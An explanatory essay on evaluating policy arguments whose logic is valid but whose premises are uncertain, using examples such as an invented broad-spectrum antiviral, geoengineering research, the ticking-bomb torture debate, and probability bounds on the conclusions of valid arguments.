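# How to judge policy proposals whose logic is valid but whose premises are speculative

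## What separates a valid argument from a sound policy?

Governments regularly receive proposals to prevent disasters that have never happened. Advocates of missile defence, of artificially cooling the climate or of limits on advanced artificial intelligence describe a danger and a remedy, and conclude that the state should act. Their reasoning can be valid and still depend on many claims about future technology and behaviour that nobody can check yet. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. Even a valid argument with true premises may not lead to a policy worth adopting.

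### Valid and sound arguments

An argument consists of one or more premises and a conclusion they are meant to support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. For example, Elizabeth owns either a Honda or a Saturn, and she does not own a Honda, so she owns a Saturn. This argument is valid even if Elizabeth owns no car. The same entry gives an equally valid argument with plainly false premises, in which all toasters are made of gold and everything made of gold can travel through time, so all toasters can travel through time.

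A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. The toaster argument is valid but unsound. Soundness is worth having because it guarantees a true conclusion, but nobody can establish it by inspecting the reasoning alone. Someone also has to check whether the premises are true, which for the toaster argument means examining toasters.

An argument can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. In another of the entry's examples, the premises are that every pope lives at the Vatican and that John Paul II lives there, and the conclusion is that he is a pope. While he was alive, all three statements were true, but the argument was invalid because a Swiss Guard could also live at the Vatican without being a pope. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that a flaw in an argument doesn't refute its conclusion. A minister who notices that a lobbyist has argued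 badly for a vaccine stockpile has therefore learned very little about whether the stockpile is a good idea.

People who argue about policy are rarely certain of their premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the example of someone who reasons that if it rains tomorrow they will get wet, that it will rain tomorrow, and that they will therefore get wet. The argument is valid, but a person unsure about the rain should usually be unsure about getting wet. A valid argument justifies certainty in its conclusion only for someone who is certain of every premise. Otherwise, doubts about separate premises can add up.

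To handle such doubts one needs the idea of conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates it with American deaths in the year 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January died during the year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.9% chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million who were 75 or older, about 1.36 million died, so the chance of dying, given that the person was at least 75, was 8.2%. In general:

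P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

Here H is the claim that the person died, and E is the claim that the person was 75 or older. The chance that the person died, given that they were 75 or older, was 0.00495 divided by 0.06036, or about 8.2%. The order matters, because the chance that the person was 75 or older, given that they died, was 57%. Many claims in policy arguments make sense only if we suppose something else. For example, nobody can estimate whether a drug would arrive in time for a pandemic without supposing that there is a pandemic.

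### Checking one step at a time

A long argument is easier to check one step at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an essayist and researcher best known for warnings about AI, gives a standard for judging each step in *Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization* (2018). A step is locally valid if, in general, it produces only true statements from true statements, whatever one thinks of the final conclusion.

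If x = y, it follows that 2x = 2y. If x does not equal y, the error was already in the premise, and doubling both sides adds no new one. But it does not follow from xy = xz that y = z. That step happens to work when x is 2 and both y and z are 3. When x = 0, y = 4 and z = 17, the premise is true because both sides equal 0, but the conclusion, 4 = 17, is false.

Adding the premise that x is not zero repairs the faulty step, and y = z then follows. Gaps in policy arguments can generally be closed the same way, by stating the missing premise. This moves the doubt from the reasoning to a premise, where people can at least see it. But since this repair is nearly always available, a valid argument is easy to produce.

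Yudkowsky argues for judging the steps of an argument apart from its conclusion because bad arguments for true conclusions are very easy to find, and people go easy on them when they like the conclusion. Someone who accepts that humans are warming the climate should still object when an ally cites one hot day as evidence, because they would dismiss an opponent who cited one cold day. In the essay's AI example, a person who doubts that machine intelligence will undergo runaway self-improvement should still reject the argument that this cannot happen because hypercomputation (computing what no ordinary computer could, even in principle) is impossible. Judging steps this way consistently also helps people reach truths they would otherwise miss. Mathematicians, for example, accept results that look wrong at first because they trust the rules for each step more than their feeling about the whole.

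The essay also compares rules of argument with laws, and claims that societies break down when people stop believing that anyone applies the rules to both sides. It offers little evidence of a modern decline of this kind (a remark by a prospective juror and a 1962 science-fiction novel), but the point about steps does not depend on it.

Careful reasoning can still reach a false conclusion. Yudkowsky gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who had several careful arguments that the Earth could not be as much as a hundred million years old. They all failed together because nobody in Kelvin's day knew about nuclear reactions. Yudkowsky regards such cases as rare, which seems right for arguments in general. That rarity is less reassuring for arguments about technology that does not exist yet, where several premises that look separate may depend on the same undiscovered fact.

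A person can check every step of a proposal's reasoning, find no errors, and still not know whether the premises are true or whether anyone should act on the proposal.

### From a claim about the world to a recommendation

"The virus will spread" is a claim that events will make true or false, while "Let us fund the drug" is a recommendation. Kock (2009), in *Choice Is Not True Or False*, explains the difference using direction of fit, a notion from the philosophy of language. A statement is meant to fit the world, whereas a proposal is meant to make the world fit the words. Kock follows Aristotle in treating argument about what to do as a separate domain, in which reasonable people may go on disagreeing however well they argue. One of the examples is the British debate over fox-hunting, where the two sides could fail to agree without either reasoning badly.

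Kock probably overstates how often this happens, since settling the facts would narrow many policy disputes. Many philosophers would also insist that "the government ought to fund the drug" can be true. Judging proposals requires only the narrower point that facts about viruses and drugs don't yield a recommendation by themselves. A recommendation also depends on what the government is trying to achieve and what it is willing to give up.

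In *The Thrusts and Parries of Policy Arguments*, Hirst (2025), a law professor at Boston University, treats a policy proposal as reasoning from a goal: the policymaker has the goal, the action would achieve it, and policymakers should generally take actions that achieve their goals. The argument usually depends most on the second claim, which Hirst breaks down further. For example, supporters of a US rule requiring companies to disclose their climate risks argued that companies do not disclose enough, that the rule would make them do so, and that investors would then be better protected. An opponent can deny any one of these claims without disputing the others.

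The word "generally" in Hirst's account distinguishes a policy recommendation from the argument about the Saturn. If Elizabeth's two premises are true, the conclusion must be true, whatever other facts hold about her. But even if a policymaker has the goal and the action is certain to achieve it, there may still be enough reason not to act, such as damage to another goal.

These arguments rest on two kinds of factual premise. A threat premise is a claim that a danger exists, or about how likely or how bad it is. A plan premise is a claim that people can carry out the remedy, that it would work, or that it is better than the alternatives. Debate teachers have long taught students a similar distinction. *Arguments*, a set of university lecture notes, lists stock questions to ask of any policy claim, including whether there is a compelling need to change the current policy and, separately, whether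 there is an alternative policy.

It is useful to separate premises about the threat from premises about the plan, because evidence for the first is seldom evidence for the second. An expert may spend forty minutes proving that a danger is real and one minute on what to do about it, and the audience can easily come away convinced of both. Critics make the reverse mistake when they show that a remedy would fail and speak as though they had shown that the danger isn't real.

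A sound policy is one worth adopting given everything that remains uncertain, including the consequences if its premises are false. Unlike a sound argument, it can rest on a premise that turns out to be false. For example, a town might justify a flood wall on the premise that a flood will come within fifty years, and it can be right to build the wall even if no flood ever comes.

### An invented case: one drug for a family of viruses

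Suppose advisers urge a government to fund a broad antiviral, a single drug that would act on a whole family of viruses, to protect against a future pandemic started by an engineered virus. Their case has five factual premises.

| Premise | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Threat | It becomes feasible to engineer a virus of a certain family that spreads easily and kills many people. |
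| Release | Threat | Somebody releases such a virus, deliberately or by accident, and a pandemic follows. |
| Efficacy | Plan | The drug would work on that family of virus, including the engineered member. |
| Timing | Plan | With the government's money, developers would finish the drug in time. |
| Reach | Plan | The drug would get to enough people to cut the death toll sharply. |

If all five premises are true, then paying for the drug must sharply cut the death toll of an engineered pandemic, because the pandemic comes, the drug exists by then, it works on the virus, and it reaches enough people to have that effect. To conclude that the government should pay, the advisers need one more premise, about values, which is that the government should pay for anything that would do this. With that premise added, the whole argument is valid.

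The argument's validity does little to settle whether the government should pay for the antiviral. An equally valid argument could be made for a copper bracelet: it would work on that family of virus, the makers would finish it in time, and it would get to enough people; therefore the government should pay for it. The two proposals differ in whether the efficacy premise is true, which has to be tested in a laboratory. The premise about values is also a problem. Taken literally, it commits the government to paying any price, which no treasury would accept. If the advisers soften it to "should generally pay", their conclusion holds only until somebody produces a good enough reason against it.

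The release premise also shows why conditional probability matters. A virus has to be feasible to make before anyone can release it, so anyone who accepts release has already accepted feasibility. It is therefore more useful to estimate the probability of release given that such a virus has become feasible, which should normally differ from the overall probability of release.

The drug in the example is invented, but the idea is plausible. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) reports that the US agency that funds medical defences against biological threats has raised a prize for such drugs to $150 million. Nine teams won $2.5 million each to develop early candidates against two viral families whose members include dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya. US regulators have not yet approved any broad-spectrum drug for these viruses, so the efficacy premise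 is still speculative for them. In *Ending respiratory infections*, Ransohoff, Petty and Sok (2026) introduce a $500 million philanthropic fund for broad-spectrum preventive products and air cleaning. They explain that the work is hard partly because respiratory viruses come in hundreds of distinct, mutating strains across several families. They also think new tools have made the problem tractable, though people starting such a fund would be expected to think so.

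The evidence on timing and reach is mixed at best. The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to prepare the world to respond to a new pandemic within 100 days. According to the Pasteur Network's summary, *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), the mission's latest implementation report found that target not yet achievable in many areas, with significant gaps in treatments and in the systems that deliver them. *INTREPID Alliance*, from the drug industry's federation, IFPMA, describes a critically thin pipeline of treatments for the 14 viral families with the greatest pandemic potential, though the industry has an interest in saying so. If the pipeline is that thin, success in time is less likely, but this is also the best reason for a government to fund the work. None of this evidence is relevant to whether anyone will engineer or release a virus.

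### Accepting too easily, dismissing too easily

One error with a proposal like this is to accept it because the logic holds. A listener follows the advisers' argument from feasibility to reach, finds no mistake in the reasoning, and feels obliged to agree. But finding no mistake shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, which is also true of the bracelet argument. The error is especially tempting when the advisers have answered every objection to their reasoning, because they may have taken questions for an hour without anyone asking whether the drug works.

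The opposite error is to dismiss the proposal because it sounds like fiction. The fact that engineered plagues appear in thrillers doesn't show that any premise is false or any step invalid. A policymaker who stops there also misses that the premises about the threat and the premises about the plan might deserve different answers. A more respectable objection is that the conclusion is so improbable that one of the premises is probably false, even if nobody can say which. Anyone who makes this objection should explain why the conclusion is so improbable, on grounds other than its resemblance to a film.

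## Which premises does a proposal leave unsaid?

An adviser with ten minutes to pitch an antiviral to a minister would probably say that somebody will soon be able to engineer a virus that could kill millions, that one drug could stop the whole family of viruses, and that the government should therefore fund the drug. Few advisers would list five factual premises and a premise about values. Leaving premises out isn't dishonest, since speakers normally expect listeners to fill them in. But a listener may fill in a false premise, or agree without filling in anything.

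In *Analysing practical argumentation*, Brun and Betz describe how to turn such a pitch into an explicit argument, which they call reconstruction. They acknowledge that this takes judgement, because several versions may fit the same words. The analyst should stay close to what the advocate said and, where two versions are equally close, choose the stronger. This is partly in the analyst's own interest, because advocates can dismiss a refutation of the weaker version by saying they never meant it.

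### Rebuilding the pitch

It is best to start with the exact recommendation, because you can't look for missing reasons until you know what they are meant to support. "Fund the drug" is too vague. Suppose the advisers, when questioned, say they want $200 million this year to develop a broad antiviral. The next step is to list the reasons they gave. They gave only two: that engineering such a virus will become feasible, and that the drug would work on the whole virus family.

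These reasons don't yet imply the recommendation. Brun and Betz suggest starting with the smallest possible repair, a premise of the form "if these reasons are true, then this conclusion is true". Here the premise would be "if such a virus becomes feasible and the drug would work on it, then the government should commit $200 million". Adding it makes the argument valid but won't persuade anyone who doubted the argument before. It is useful because we can then ask why anyone would believe it. Someone who did would presumably also accept the premises about release, timing and reach, and hold some view about what governments should spend money on.

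The proposal also assumes, without saying so, that developers would not finish the drug in time without the government's money, and that the government couldn't save more lives by spending the $200 million on something else. Both must be true to justify the spending for any treasury with a limited budget. The first is not obvious, since a public prize and a philanthropic fund already support similar work.

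The last step is to suppose that each premise in turn is false, leave the others alone, and ask whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the recommendation depends on that premise. If the drug would not work on the engineered virus, the government should not buy it for this purpose. If developers would finish in time without the government's money, the government should not spend it. If a pandemic would kill tens of thousands of people and not millions, the drug might still be worth $20 million, so denying a premise can shrink a recommendation without reversing it.

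If we deny that anyone will release the virus, the advisers' argument fails, but a government that cares about dengue might still fund the drug because it might also treat dengue. In that case, the argument depends on the release premise but the policy doesn't. We should therefore test whether the recommendation still holds without the premise, considering every reason for it. This test can also miss premises that substitute for each other. If either hospitals or pharmacies could distribute the drug, denying just one of those premises doesn't change the recommendation, but denying both does, because the drug would then have no way to reach patients.

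Before relying on the test, the analyst should check that each important word keeps one meaning throughout. Suppose the advisers report that the drug works on every virus in the family, and add that a drug that works will save lives. The first claim may be about viruses in a laboratory dish, while the second is true only of drugs that work in patients. Brun and Betz recommend numbering the meanings, as in "risk1" for known probabilities and "risk2" for unwanted outcomes. Doing the same with "works" shows that the advisers need another premise, that a drug that stops the virus in a dish will also stop it in people, which many promising drugs fail to do.

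### Goals, means and the questions to ask about them

Most policy proposals start from a goal, as in Hirst's account, and this shared pattern makes their missing premises easier to guess. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued such patterns of reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and listed critical questions for each. *Practical Reasoning Arguments* (Macagno and Walton, 2018) gives the basic scheme for reasoning about what to do: an agent has a goal, an action is a means to that goal, so the agent should perform the action.

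This is not a valid argument. Someone who wants to be warm could set fire to the house. The scheme creates only a presumption in favour of acting, which holds until somebody raises a good enough doubt. Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, give a fuller version for cases where the goal requires at least one of several actions. The agent must also have selected one of them as acceptable or as the most acceptable, know of nothing that makes it impossible, and prefer reaching the goal to avoiding the action. Their five critical questions fit the antiviral easily:

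| Question | What it might turn up |
|---|---|
| Are there other means to the goal? | Vaccines, or cleaner indoor air |
| Is this one acceptable, or the best? | Cleaner air might protect against more kinds of virus |
| Is it possible? | Nobody may be able to make one drug for the whole family |
| Does it have bad side effects? | Heavy use could breed resistant viruses |
| Does the agent have conflicting goals? | Hospitals need the same $200 million |

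Asking the questions also reveals the flaw in an argument that the British television comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* made famous: something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done. The meaning of "something" changes between the premises, from an action that would help with the problem to any action at all, such as wearing a copper bracelet.

Even if "something" means the same in both places and the proposal would help, the conclusion doesn't follow, because another action might help more or the side effects might be worse than the problem. Brun and Betz offer two general principles that could serve as the missing premise. The first says that if a goal ought to be reached and will not be reached unless the agent acts in a certain way, the agent ought to act that way. The second says that the agent ought to take an action that would reach the goal if no alternative is more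 suitable and the side effects are negligible by comparison. People who say "we have no choice" are appealing to the first principle, and they are usually wrong about having no choice. Appealing to the second requires comparing alternatives, which the politician in the joke does not do.

It is less clear how much comparison is enough. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz's modest standard that a choice is rational only if the chooser recognised no clearly better reasons for one of the alternatives. A government could meet that standard by barely examining the alternatives.

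Walton and Godden's account of what happens after a critical question has the same weakness. The question suspends the argument until the advocate answers, but the answer can be perfunctory. Asked "are there other means?", an adviser may reply, "I can't think of any. Can you?" The questioner must then produce an alternative. This is too easy on an adviser asking for $200 million, though it seems fair in casual conversation. The adviser knows far more about the alternatives than the minister does and has the least reason to mention them.

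Macagno and Walton also point out that the basic scheme leaves out people's values and how they describe the situation. For example, if officials call an outbreak an attack rather than a laboratory accident, their colleagues will think about retaliation instead of inspections. A reconstruction should therefore include the description as a premise, since people who seem to disagree about means may actually disagree about what happened.

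### Checking assumptions as a routine

People are bad at noticing premises that all their colleagues share. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of techniques for intelligence analysts, was written partly to address this difficulty. In its key assumptions check, analysts review their current line of reasoning, write down every premise behind it, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for their conclusion to hold. The last step is the same as the denial test. RAND built a method for military planning, called Assumption-Based Planning, around this test, which also suits plans for reducing AI risk.

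*A Tradecraft Primer* uses the example of the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, in which ten people died. The snipers were a Black man and a Black teenager in a dark blue Chevrolet, but many people assumed that the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The assumption about the van mattered more than the assumption that he acted alone. Officers watching for white vans could let the right car through, while an accomplice would hardly have changed which car they were looking for.

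An explicit check might have stopped investigators from narrowing the search too early, as the manual suggests, but it is easy to choose the right assumptions to doubt once the culprits are known. The example is better evidence that people make this kind of mistake than that the check prevents it. Still, the check takes little effort and, unlike an argument in a meeting, it lets a junior analyst question a premise because the procedure requires it.

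### Arming the future

In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist and Nobel laureate, revived the idea of cooling the Earth by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Crutzen thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy, but had little hope that governments would do it. The philosopher Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, reconstructs the resulting case for research in nine lines, which can be shortened to five:

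1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change, but governments have made little progress and will probably not make much more soon.
2. If so, we may eventually (probably in fifty years or more) face a choice between catastrophe and geoengineering.
3. Both are bad, but geoengineering is less bad, so if we have to choose we should choose it.
4. Unless we start serious research soon, we will not be able to choose it.
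5. Therefore we need to start that research now.

Gardiner aims to show that this argument can be refused, though it sounds almost impossible to refuse. One missing premise is that people should choose the lesser of two evils, which University of Colorado course notes include explicitly in their version of the argument. Gardiner thinks even this premise is open to doubt. Many people would refuse to kill their own grandmother in cold blood to prevent some greater evil, and it is hard to prove them irrational. Most of them would probably still accept the principle for sulphate particles.

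The step to the conclusion that research should start now needs much more support. It assumes that nothing else would prepare future people better, but Gardiner lists several alternatives. Governments could pay for a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap, stockpile solar panels for an emergency, or set up an international programme for climate refugees. The step also assumes that research won't help cause the emergency, which it could do if politicians relax about emissions because scientists are working on a technical fix.

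Gardiner also points out that "we" changes meaning during the argument. The people who should start research are today's adults, whose failure to cut emissions would cause the emergency, but those who may have to choose between catastrophe and geoengineering are mostly children or not yet born. Once these groups are separated, the argument is that if we fail to cut emissions, our descendants may face a terrible choice, so we should do some research for them. Perhaps we should, but research then looks like a small part of what we would owe them. Gardiner suggests we might also owe them a large compensation fund.

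Gardiner parodies the argument to show its weakness. In the parody, the world may collapse into chaos unless emissions fall soon, and a family may have to choose between starving and fighting for survival. Fighting is less bad, but the family will not be able to choose it unless they prepare seriously now, so they should prepare now. Gardiner imagines them building fortified camps and taking the children out of school to train them in combat. Hardly anybody would accept this conclusion today, though the reasoning has the same form as the original argument.

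Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, took up the same argument for a different purpose, to make its assumptions explicit without affirming or denying them, so that readers could see which objections damage it. Betz and Cacean (2012), in *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering*, did this on a larger scale in a study for the German research ministry. They rebuilt the central case for research into any such technology as follows:

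| Premise | What the premise requires | A reason for doubting it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | The technology should be ready for use at some future time | Using it might be wrong in any circumstances |
| Effectiveness | Research now would probably make it ready in time | Useful results may take too long |
| No better route | No more suitable way exists to make it ready in time | Critics had offered few arguments |
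| Side effects | The side effects of research are negligible compared with being ready | Research may weaken efforts to cut emissions, or gain a momentum nobody can stop |
| Means and ends | If all the other premises are true, research ought to start | It may leave out other moral considerations |

Betz and Cacean found that hardly anyone in the debate had stated this argument, and they could cite nobody for it. They inferred it from the supporting arguments and objections, which made sense only if people had something like it in mind. This is probably common in public debates, since each side thinks the central premises are too obvious to mention.

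They also applied what amounts to the denial test. On their analysis, research aimed at readiness would be wrong if readiness is undesirable, if a better route exists, or if the side effects are not negligible. This applies only to research with that aim. Somebody might instead want research to expose the technology's dangers and discourage its hasty use. That person can give up the readiness premise but still has to defend the claims about side effects and better routes. Denying the readiness premise would then change what the scientists study, but would not necessarily end the research.

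The readiness premise depends on a further argument. It starts from the claim that a situation may arise in which nobody has usable probabilities, doing without the technology could be catastrophic, and the worst result of using it would be clearly less bad than the worst result of not using it. Betz and Cacean add the principle that people should then choose the option whose worst result is least bad. They also need two premises, that a technology people may have to use should be ready unless weightier moral reasons count against it, and that no such reasons exist.

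This detail lets us identify which premise an objection disputes. A critic who warns that sulphates might make the worst climate damage worse disputes the comparison of worst results, and further research might reduce that doubt. A critic who thinks it worse to alter the climate deliberately than by accident claims that there are weightier moral reasons, and no experiment will settle that. Betz and Cacean's fuller version also avoids Gardiner's parody, because a family that leaves for the hills has better ways to prepare, and ruining the children's education is not a negligible side effect. Gardiner could answer that geoengineering research has the same faults, but the dispute would then be about alternatives and side effects, where evidence can help.

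Defenders of research dispute the most damaging of these doubts, that research will weaken efforts to cut emissions. Betz and Cacean report two replies. David Keith and colleagues say that research and emission cuts can go on together, and the Royal Society says that nobody knows how large the trade-off is. In an essay summarised in Conversable Economist's *Is Geoengineering Research Objectionable?* (2021), Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker go further and call research the best defence against this problem. That is plausible if experiments go badly, since politicians would then find it harder to promise a cheap fix, but successful experiments might make that promise easier.

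Other replies concern what happens without research. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* (2021) points out that the prospect of geoengineering will almost certainly influence some future climate decisions, and that nobody can ensure it is never used. Refusing to study it would then leave people ignorant without making them safe. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Need for Climate Engineering Research* supports much deeper emission cuts but warns that even those might not be enough. An emergency might therefore follow even an honest effort to cut emissions, which weakens Gardiner's complaint that we would be preparing for the results of our own moral failure. Gardiner also suggests that geoengineering could leave a moral stain on those who choose it. An essay excerpted in carbondioxide-removal.eu's *On the Ethics of Climate Engineering* (2014) rejects that description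 as misguided.

These replies make a reasonable case for some research. They don't restore the original argument, because each one supplies a premise that it lacked.

### The ticking bomb

The ticking-bomb argument for torture leaves even more unsaid. In the usual story, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. The bomb will soon kill thousands of people, and only torture will make the prisoner reveal where it is. Most people who hear this feel that the police should torture the prisoner. Some writers conclude from this that the law should allow torture in emergencies.

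Henry Shue's *Torture* (1978) discusses a version with a nuclear device in Paris. Shue could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like that, but he pointed out that the story takes for granted that the prisoner certainly planted the device and that it will go off. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2005), he added that the story also assumes the prisoner talks promptly and truthfully, and that the torture happens once and never spreads. By then he favoured a ban without exceptions.

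David Luban's *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005) describes a more realistic case. Officials suspect that there may be a plot, and they hold somebody who may or may not know about it. They must decide whether to torture this person, for how many days, and when to conclude that there was nothing to learn. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario*, a campaigning text, lists similar hidden assumptions. Together, these critics' main points are that the story works only if:

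- there is a bomb, and officials know it;
- they have the right person, who knows where it is;
- torture will produce the truth before the bomb goes off;
- nothing else, such as evacuation or ordinary questioning, would save the victims;
- the torturers want only this information, and stop when they get it;
- the case is isolated.

Rejecting almost any of these premises changes the verdict. If officials are unsure whom they are holding, they may be torturing an innocent person. The timing premise is especially problematic because the urgency that seems to justify torture also helps the prisoner, who only has to hold out until the explosion. The prisoner could also give a false address, and the police would waste their remaining time searching the wrong building.

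Even if every item on the list were true, the list would support only a single act of torture. To support a law or policy, the argument also needs the premise that if torture would be right in this case, the state should have a standing arrangement for it. Luban objects that real interrogators work under policies, training and orders, and don't make isolated choices in desperate moments. *Torture, Terrorism and the State* (Bufacchi and Arrigo, 2006) makes the same point by describing the harm to institutions. A state that wants to torture effectively at short notice needs people who know how to do it, doctors to assist and lawyers to protect them. It must recruit them before any bomb exists, and they will remain after the emergency is over.

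Gardiner's objection to arming the future has the same structure. To be able to choose a lesser evil in an emergency, people must prepare for it beforehand, and the preparations have effects whether or not the emergency comes. Torture provides some evidence of what those effects are like. Albie Sachs, later a judge on South Africa's Constitutional Court, was tortured by the apartheid state's security forces. Jeff McMahan's *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy* quotes him recalling that there was no ticking bomb nearby, "as in 99.9 percent of cases where forms of torture are used". The percentage is a figure of speech, but the history of torture supports the general point that such emergencies are rarely present when torture is used.

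Defenders have answered both the list and the objection about policy. Uwe Steinhoff's "Justifying Defensive Torture", in a collection edited by Clucas, Johnstone and Ward, compares torture with self-defence. If the police may kill an attacker to save an innocent person, Steinhoff sees no reason why they may never torture one for the same purpose, since death is usually worse. On this view the case doesn't have to involve a city or a nuclear device. Nor does it require certainty, because we don't demand certainty from people who defend themselves. Critics reply that a prisoner in handcuffs is no longer attacking anybody. Steinhoff answers that a bomber who keeps the bomb's location secret is still carrying out the attack, which is a fair answer if the prisoner is the bomber.

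Alan Dershowitz's *Why Terrorism Works* (2002) addresses the objection about policy by arguing for a standing policy. Dershowitz expects officials to torture in a real emergency whatever the law says, and would prefer them to ask a judge for a warrant, so that somebody is accountable and torture becomes rarer. The argument depends on the premise that judges would often refuse warrants. Luban doubts this because the judges would come from the same political culture that had just made torture legal.

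A person can also accept the verdict on the imagined case and still reject the policy. McMahan has argued that torture could be morally justified in rare circumstances, but that the law should prohibit it absolutely because officials who are allowed an exception will use it when they shouldn't. The UN Convention against Torture, quoted in Spagnoli's *The Little Door to Hell*, also makes the legal ban absolute, allowing "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever". Corrigan's *Hiding Behind the Hypothetical* (2008) goes further and holds that torture is never morally justifiable, partly because it damages the ethical foundations of the state. In 1978 Shue took a position between these, arguing that torture should stay illegal and that an official who sincerely believed a case was the exception should have to break the law and then justify doing so in court.

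## How probable is the conclusion when every premise is uncertain?

An analyst who writes out all the premises of a proposal will rarely find one that is certain. Even if each premise seems likely, the conclusion may not be. Its probability depends largely on how many premises there are and how doubtful each one is.

In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) describes a student, John, who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John then meets Bright hurrying to an appointment elsewhere and infers that Dullard will give the lecture. The notice could be wrong and Bright could be lying, but if John is at least 99% sure of each premise, he should be at least 98% sure of his conclusion.

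### Adding up the doubts

The 98% comes from a theorem about uncertainty. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus its probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.01, which is the chance that it is false. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, proved that the conclusion of a valid argument can be no more uncertain than the sum of its premises' uncertainties. The philosopher Ernest Adams, whom Edgington credits with first seeing why this matters, built a theory of reasoning on it. For premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C:

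U(C) ≤ U(A₁) + U(A₂) + … + U(Aₙ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false.
2. The chance that the conclusion is false is therefore no greater than the chance that at least one premise is false.
3. That chance is no greater than the sum of the chances that each premise is false. The sum can be too high, because it counts a case twice if two premises fail in it.

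For John, the sum is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The proof holds even if the premises aren't independent, that is, even if the truth of some changes the probability of others.

Uncertain premises can guarantee a minimum probability for the conclusion only if the argument is valid. Edgington supposes it is 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. It must then be at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. If they play tennis instead, nothing follows about Mary's chances against Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

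Edgington illustrates the theorem with a matchbox of length 1 that contains two matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise. The matches represent the probabilities of two premises, and their overlap represents the probability that both are true. The matches overlap by at least 0.7 wherever they lie, and by exactly 0.7 when they are at opposite ends of the box and together cover its whole length.

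In longer arguments too, the conclusion is as uncertain as the theorem allows when no two premises ever fail together and the failure of any one makes the conclusion false. Suppes constructed a series of premises like this, in which the failure of one guarantees that all the later ones hold, but few real arguments resemble it. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that we usually think of premises as separately acquired pieces of information, where an error in one need not cast doubt on another. The sum of the premises' uncertainties is therefore a worst case for the conclusion.

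The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox does reach the worst case. Imagine a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize. The claim that ticket 1 will not win has a probability of 0.999999, and so does the same claim about every other ticket. If a high probability is ever enough for accepting a claim, we should accept each of these. But together they imply that no ticket will win, which is false. Under the theorem, this can happen because a million uncertainties of one millionth add up to 1, and they never overlap, since only one ticket can win.

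Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, reports Kyburg's lesson that someone can reasonably accept two claims without being committed to accepting both together. Makinson's own similar puzzle concerns a textbook author who believed every statement in the book, yet acknowledged in the preface that some errors must remain. Makinson advises that we continue to combine claims but treat this as "lossy", like compressing a digital image. Each combination may lose some probability, but we can calculate the most it could lose. That loss is easily tolerable in a policy argument with three solid premises.

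### Premises that count for less

The simple sum treats every premise as though the conclusion depended on it. Adams found a tighter limit by giving less weight to premises the argument could do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with four premises, p, q, r and s, and the conclusion "p and (q or r)". For example, p could be the claim that an antiviral works, q that hospitals could distribute it, r that pharmacies could, and s that it comes as a pill. The conclusion is then that the antiviral works and that hospitals or pharmacies could distribute it.

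| Premise | Probability | Uncertainty | Weight | Weighted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p: the drug works | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1 | 1/11 |
| q: hospitals could distribute it | 9/11 | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| r: pharmacies could distribute it | 9/11 | 2/11 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| s: it comes as a pill | 7/11 | 4/11 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 9/11 | | 3/11 |

By the simple sum, the conclusion's uncertainty could be as high as 9/11, which guarantees almost nothing. But the conclusion follows without s, so we can drop s and lower the limit to 5/11. Adams lowers it further by weighting the premises. A set of premises is essential if the conclusion no longer follows once we remove the whole set. Here p is essential by itself, while q and r are essential only as a pair, because either can replace the other. A premise's weight is one divided by the size of the smallest essential set it belongs to, counting only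 sets with no superfluous members. So p has a weight of 1, q and r have 1/2 each, and s, which belongs to no such set, has 0. Multiplying each premise's uncertainty by its weight before adding gives a limit of 3/11.

Even this limit can be too cautious. Adams and Levine calculated that the exact maximum for arguments of this form is the uncertainty of p plus the smaller of the uncertainties of q and r. In the encyclopedia's example, that also comes to 3/11. But if hospitals are more dependable than pharmacies, so that q has an uncertainty of 1/11 and r has 5/11, the weighted sum is 4/11 while the maximum is only 2/11, because the higher uncertainty of r doesn't add to it.

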